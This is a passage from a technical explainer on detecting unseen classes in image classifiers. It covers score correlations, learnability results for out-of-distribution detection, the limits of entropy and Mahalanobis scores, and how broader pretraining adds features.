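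No published study seems to measure how often entropy and feature norm miss the same unseen classes. The closest figures come from *CORE*, which combines a confidence score with a score based on the direction of the part of the feature vector that doesn't affect confidence. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between these two signals in a ResNet-18 tested with house numbers, and 0.40 in a ResNet-50 tested with ImageNet-O. The two signals in another method, NNGuide, had a correlation of 0.75 in a ResNet-18, which Yang and colleagues attribute to both using the full feature vector. Entropy and feature norm are also both computed from the full vector, so their correlation might be closer to NNGuide's. But adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and therefore doesn't change entropy, which could make the correlation lower.

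A low correlation between two signals isn't enough to make combining them useful. The two signals in the ComboOOD method had a correlation of −0.06 in the same type of network, but one had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, so it contributed only noise.

*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) describes a detector that combines several scores. Its designers measured the correlations between scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs and left out scores that closely tracked others. The correlations differed between ResNets and vision transformers, so two signals that complement each other in one branch may be redundant in another. The same check on a branch would need only that branch's own images. However, two signals that vary independently on a branch's known classes, such as cats and dogs, could still both miss the same unseen class, such as ducks.

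*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) reports that adding a signal can make detection worse for some combinations. Li and colleagues added a standardized Mahalanobis distance to the largest softmax probability. The sum helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes absent from ImageNet.

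### What known classes alone can teach

Some failures would remain however well the score was designed. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a method that trains only on known classes can learn to reject unfamiliar ones. They measure its overall error as

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

R_in is the error on known classes, R_out is the error on unfamiliar images, and α is the share of test images that are unfamiliar. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations if one method, given enough training images, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in all of them.

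A necessary condition is that a single classifier can come as close as desired to the lowest error on known and unfamiliar images at the same time. This fails if the two groups overlap. Suppose 20% of the known images look exactly like 20% of the unfamiliar ones, and all the other images are easy. A classifier can reduce the error on known images (R_in) to 0 by accepting the lookalikes, or the error on unfamiliar images (R_out) to 0 by rejecting them, but it can't do both. If half the test images are unfamiliar, the overall error is at least 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

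The best choice also depends on α. Accepting the lookalikes causes fewer errors than rejecting them if unfamiliar images are rare, but more if they are common. Training images from the known classes don't show how common unfamiliar images are.

Fang and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can learn detection in every situation. Even if seen and unseen classes don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable when the available classifiers have finite VC dimension, a measure of their complexity, and can accept infinitely many inputs. An unseen class could lie in a gap between branch A's training examples, no matter how many cats and dogs they include.

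They also found conditions under which detection is possible:

- If known and unfamiliar images don't overlap, detection with a large enough fully connected network is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition in principle. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the guarantee is of little practical use.
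- If there are only finitely many possible distributions of known images, detection is learnable exactly when each has a classifier that is nearly optimal both for the known images and for every unfamiliar distribution that could occur with them.
- If unfamiliar images always stay at least a fixed distance from known ones, detection is learnable with a suitable family of classifiers.

The third result covers images that differ clearly from the known classes in both content and style. Images of classes from another branch often resemble known ones, and Fang and colleagues warn that detection may not be learnable in that case.

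*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on α, but the same ranking must work for every unseen class that might appear. If two unseen classes overlap with different known images, the best ranking for one may not be the best for the other. The paper concludes that we shouldn't expect one detector to work in all situations.

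Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more positive results by letting the required number of training images vary between situations. A lack of overlap between known and unfamiliar images is still not enough to make detection learnable, but a minimum distance τ between them is enough. A detector can then accept only the images within τ of a training image. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and it accepts more of the known images as the training set grows.

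This rule would be hard to apply to the sparrows. The tree sparrow is only 0.2 away from the house sparrow in branch C's features. With τ below 0.2, the branch would need a training image almost identical to each new house sparrow it should accept. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and standard benchmarks are more favorable than the theory's worst cases.

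### Do such scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues object to detecting unseen classes with a classifier trained only on known ones. They extend their criticism of entropy to distance scores, which measure only whether the features are unusual. Neither kind of score is the probability that an image comes from an unseen class.

Four confidence scores, including entropy, had an average FPR95 of over 60% on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, so most of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. On pictures of striped surfaces, the scores did about as well as guessing. The problem also occurred in text. The language model BART was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its confidence scores had an FPR95 above 92% on question-and-sentence pairs from a different task.

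Adding a reject class didn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. This is less of a problem for classes from other branches when the designer can use their images as negative examples, but it still applies to unknown classes.

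Even a perfect model of the known images might not be enough to detect unseen classes, because the best score is a likelihood ratio, which also requires some information about the unfamiliar images. TPL compares each group with the others for the same reason.

But a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and Garov and Chaudhuri say that they work reasonably well in practice. Even a detector with an FPR95 of 60% rejects 40% of unfamiliar images while wrongly rejecting 5% of known ones. If all errors are equally costly, it reduces the total whenever

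0.40α > 0.05(1 − α)

or when more than one image in nine is unfamiliar. About a quarter of the ISIC 2019 test images belong to the unknown category. At these rates, a detector would prevent about 819 errors there and cause at most 310. If only one image in a hundred were unfamiliar, it would prevent four errors per thousand images and cause up to 50.

This is a strong argument for using imperfect detectors where unfamiliar images are common or missing one is especially harmful. But low entropy and a normal norm don't prove that an image is familiar. The misses are also spread unevenly across classes, so a detector that does well on average may accept nearly every image from one unseen class.

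### What distances and broader pretraining add

A network pretrained on many kinds of bird might have features for crown colour, even if branch C's final layer ignores them. Suppose a grey crown and a chestnut crown each activate their own feature with a strength of 5. The branch's probabilities stay the same, but the other measurements change:

| Features available to branch C | Tree sparrow's norm relative to house sparrow's | Distance between the two feature vectors |
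|---|---|---|
| Back and breast | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Back, breast and grey crown | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Back, breast, grey crown and chestnut crown | 0.98 | 7.1 |

Adding only the grey-crown feature makes the norm more informative, because the tree sparrow lacks it. Adding the chestnut-crown feature as well returns the norm to its usual level, although the network now detects both colours. A distance score can use this extra information because it depends on which features are active as well as their strength.

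*Perturb and Correct* (2026), which proposes a way to make several predictors from one trained network, compares the Mahalanobis distance, computed on normalized features, with confidence, measured by the largest softmax probability. For unfamiliar images that resembled the known ones, distance had an AUROC of 0.788 and confidence had 0.735. For less similar images, the AUROCs were 0.926 and 0.860. Distance performed better in both cases, but similar classes were much harder to detect with either score.

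The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help in every network. In Ray's comparison, its ordinary form had an average AUROC of 0.679, well below the 0.867 of the largest softmax probability. The distance to nearby training images reached 0.897.

Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features explain part of the problem. They reduced the features to a smaller number of combinations, using the unfamiliar images to decide how many to keep. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so a designer can't choose the right ones without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

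Broader pretraining generally improves detection because the network learns more features, but progress is slow on unseen classes that resemble the training classes. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on a vast collection of internet images. With this network, the oracle's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 points below perfect. Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features caused much of that gap. Pretraining may give a branch a feature for crown colour, but training on house sparrows and robins doesn't teach the branch that crown colour distinguishes the next unfamiliar bird.
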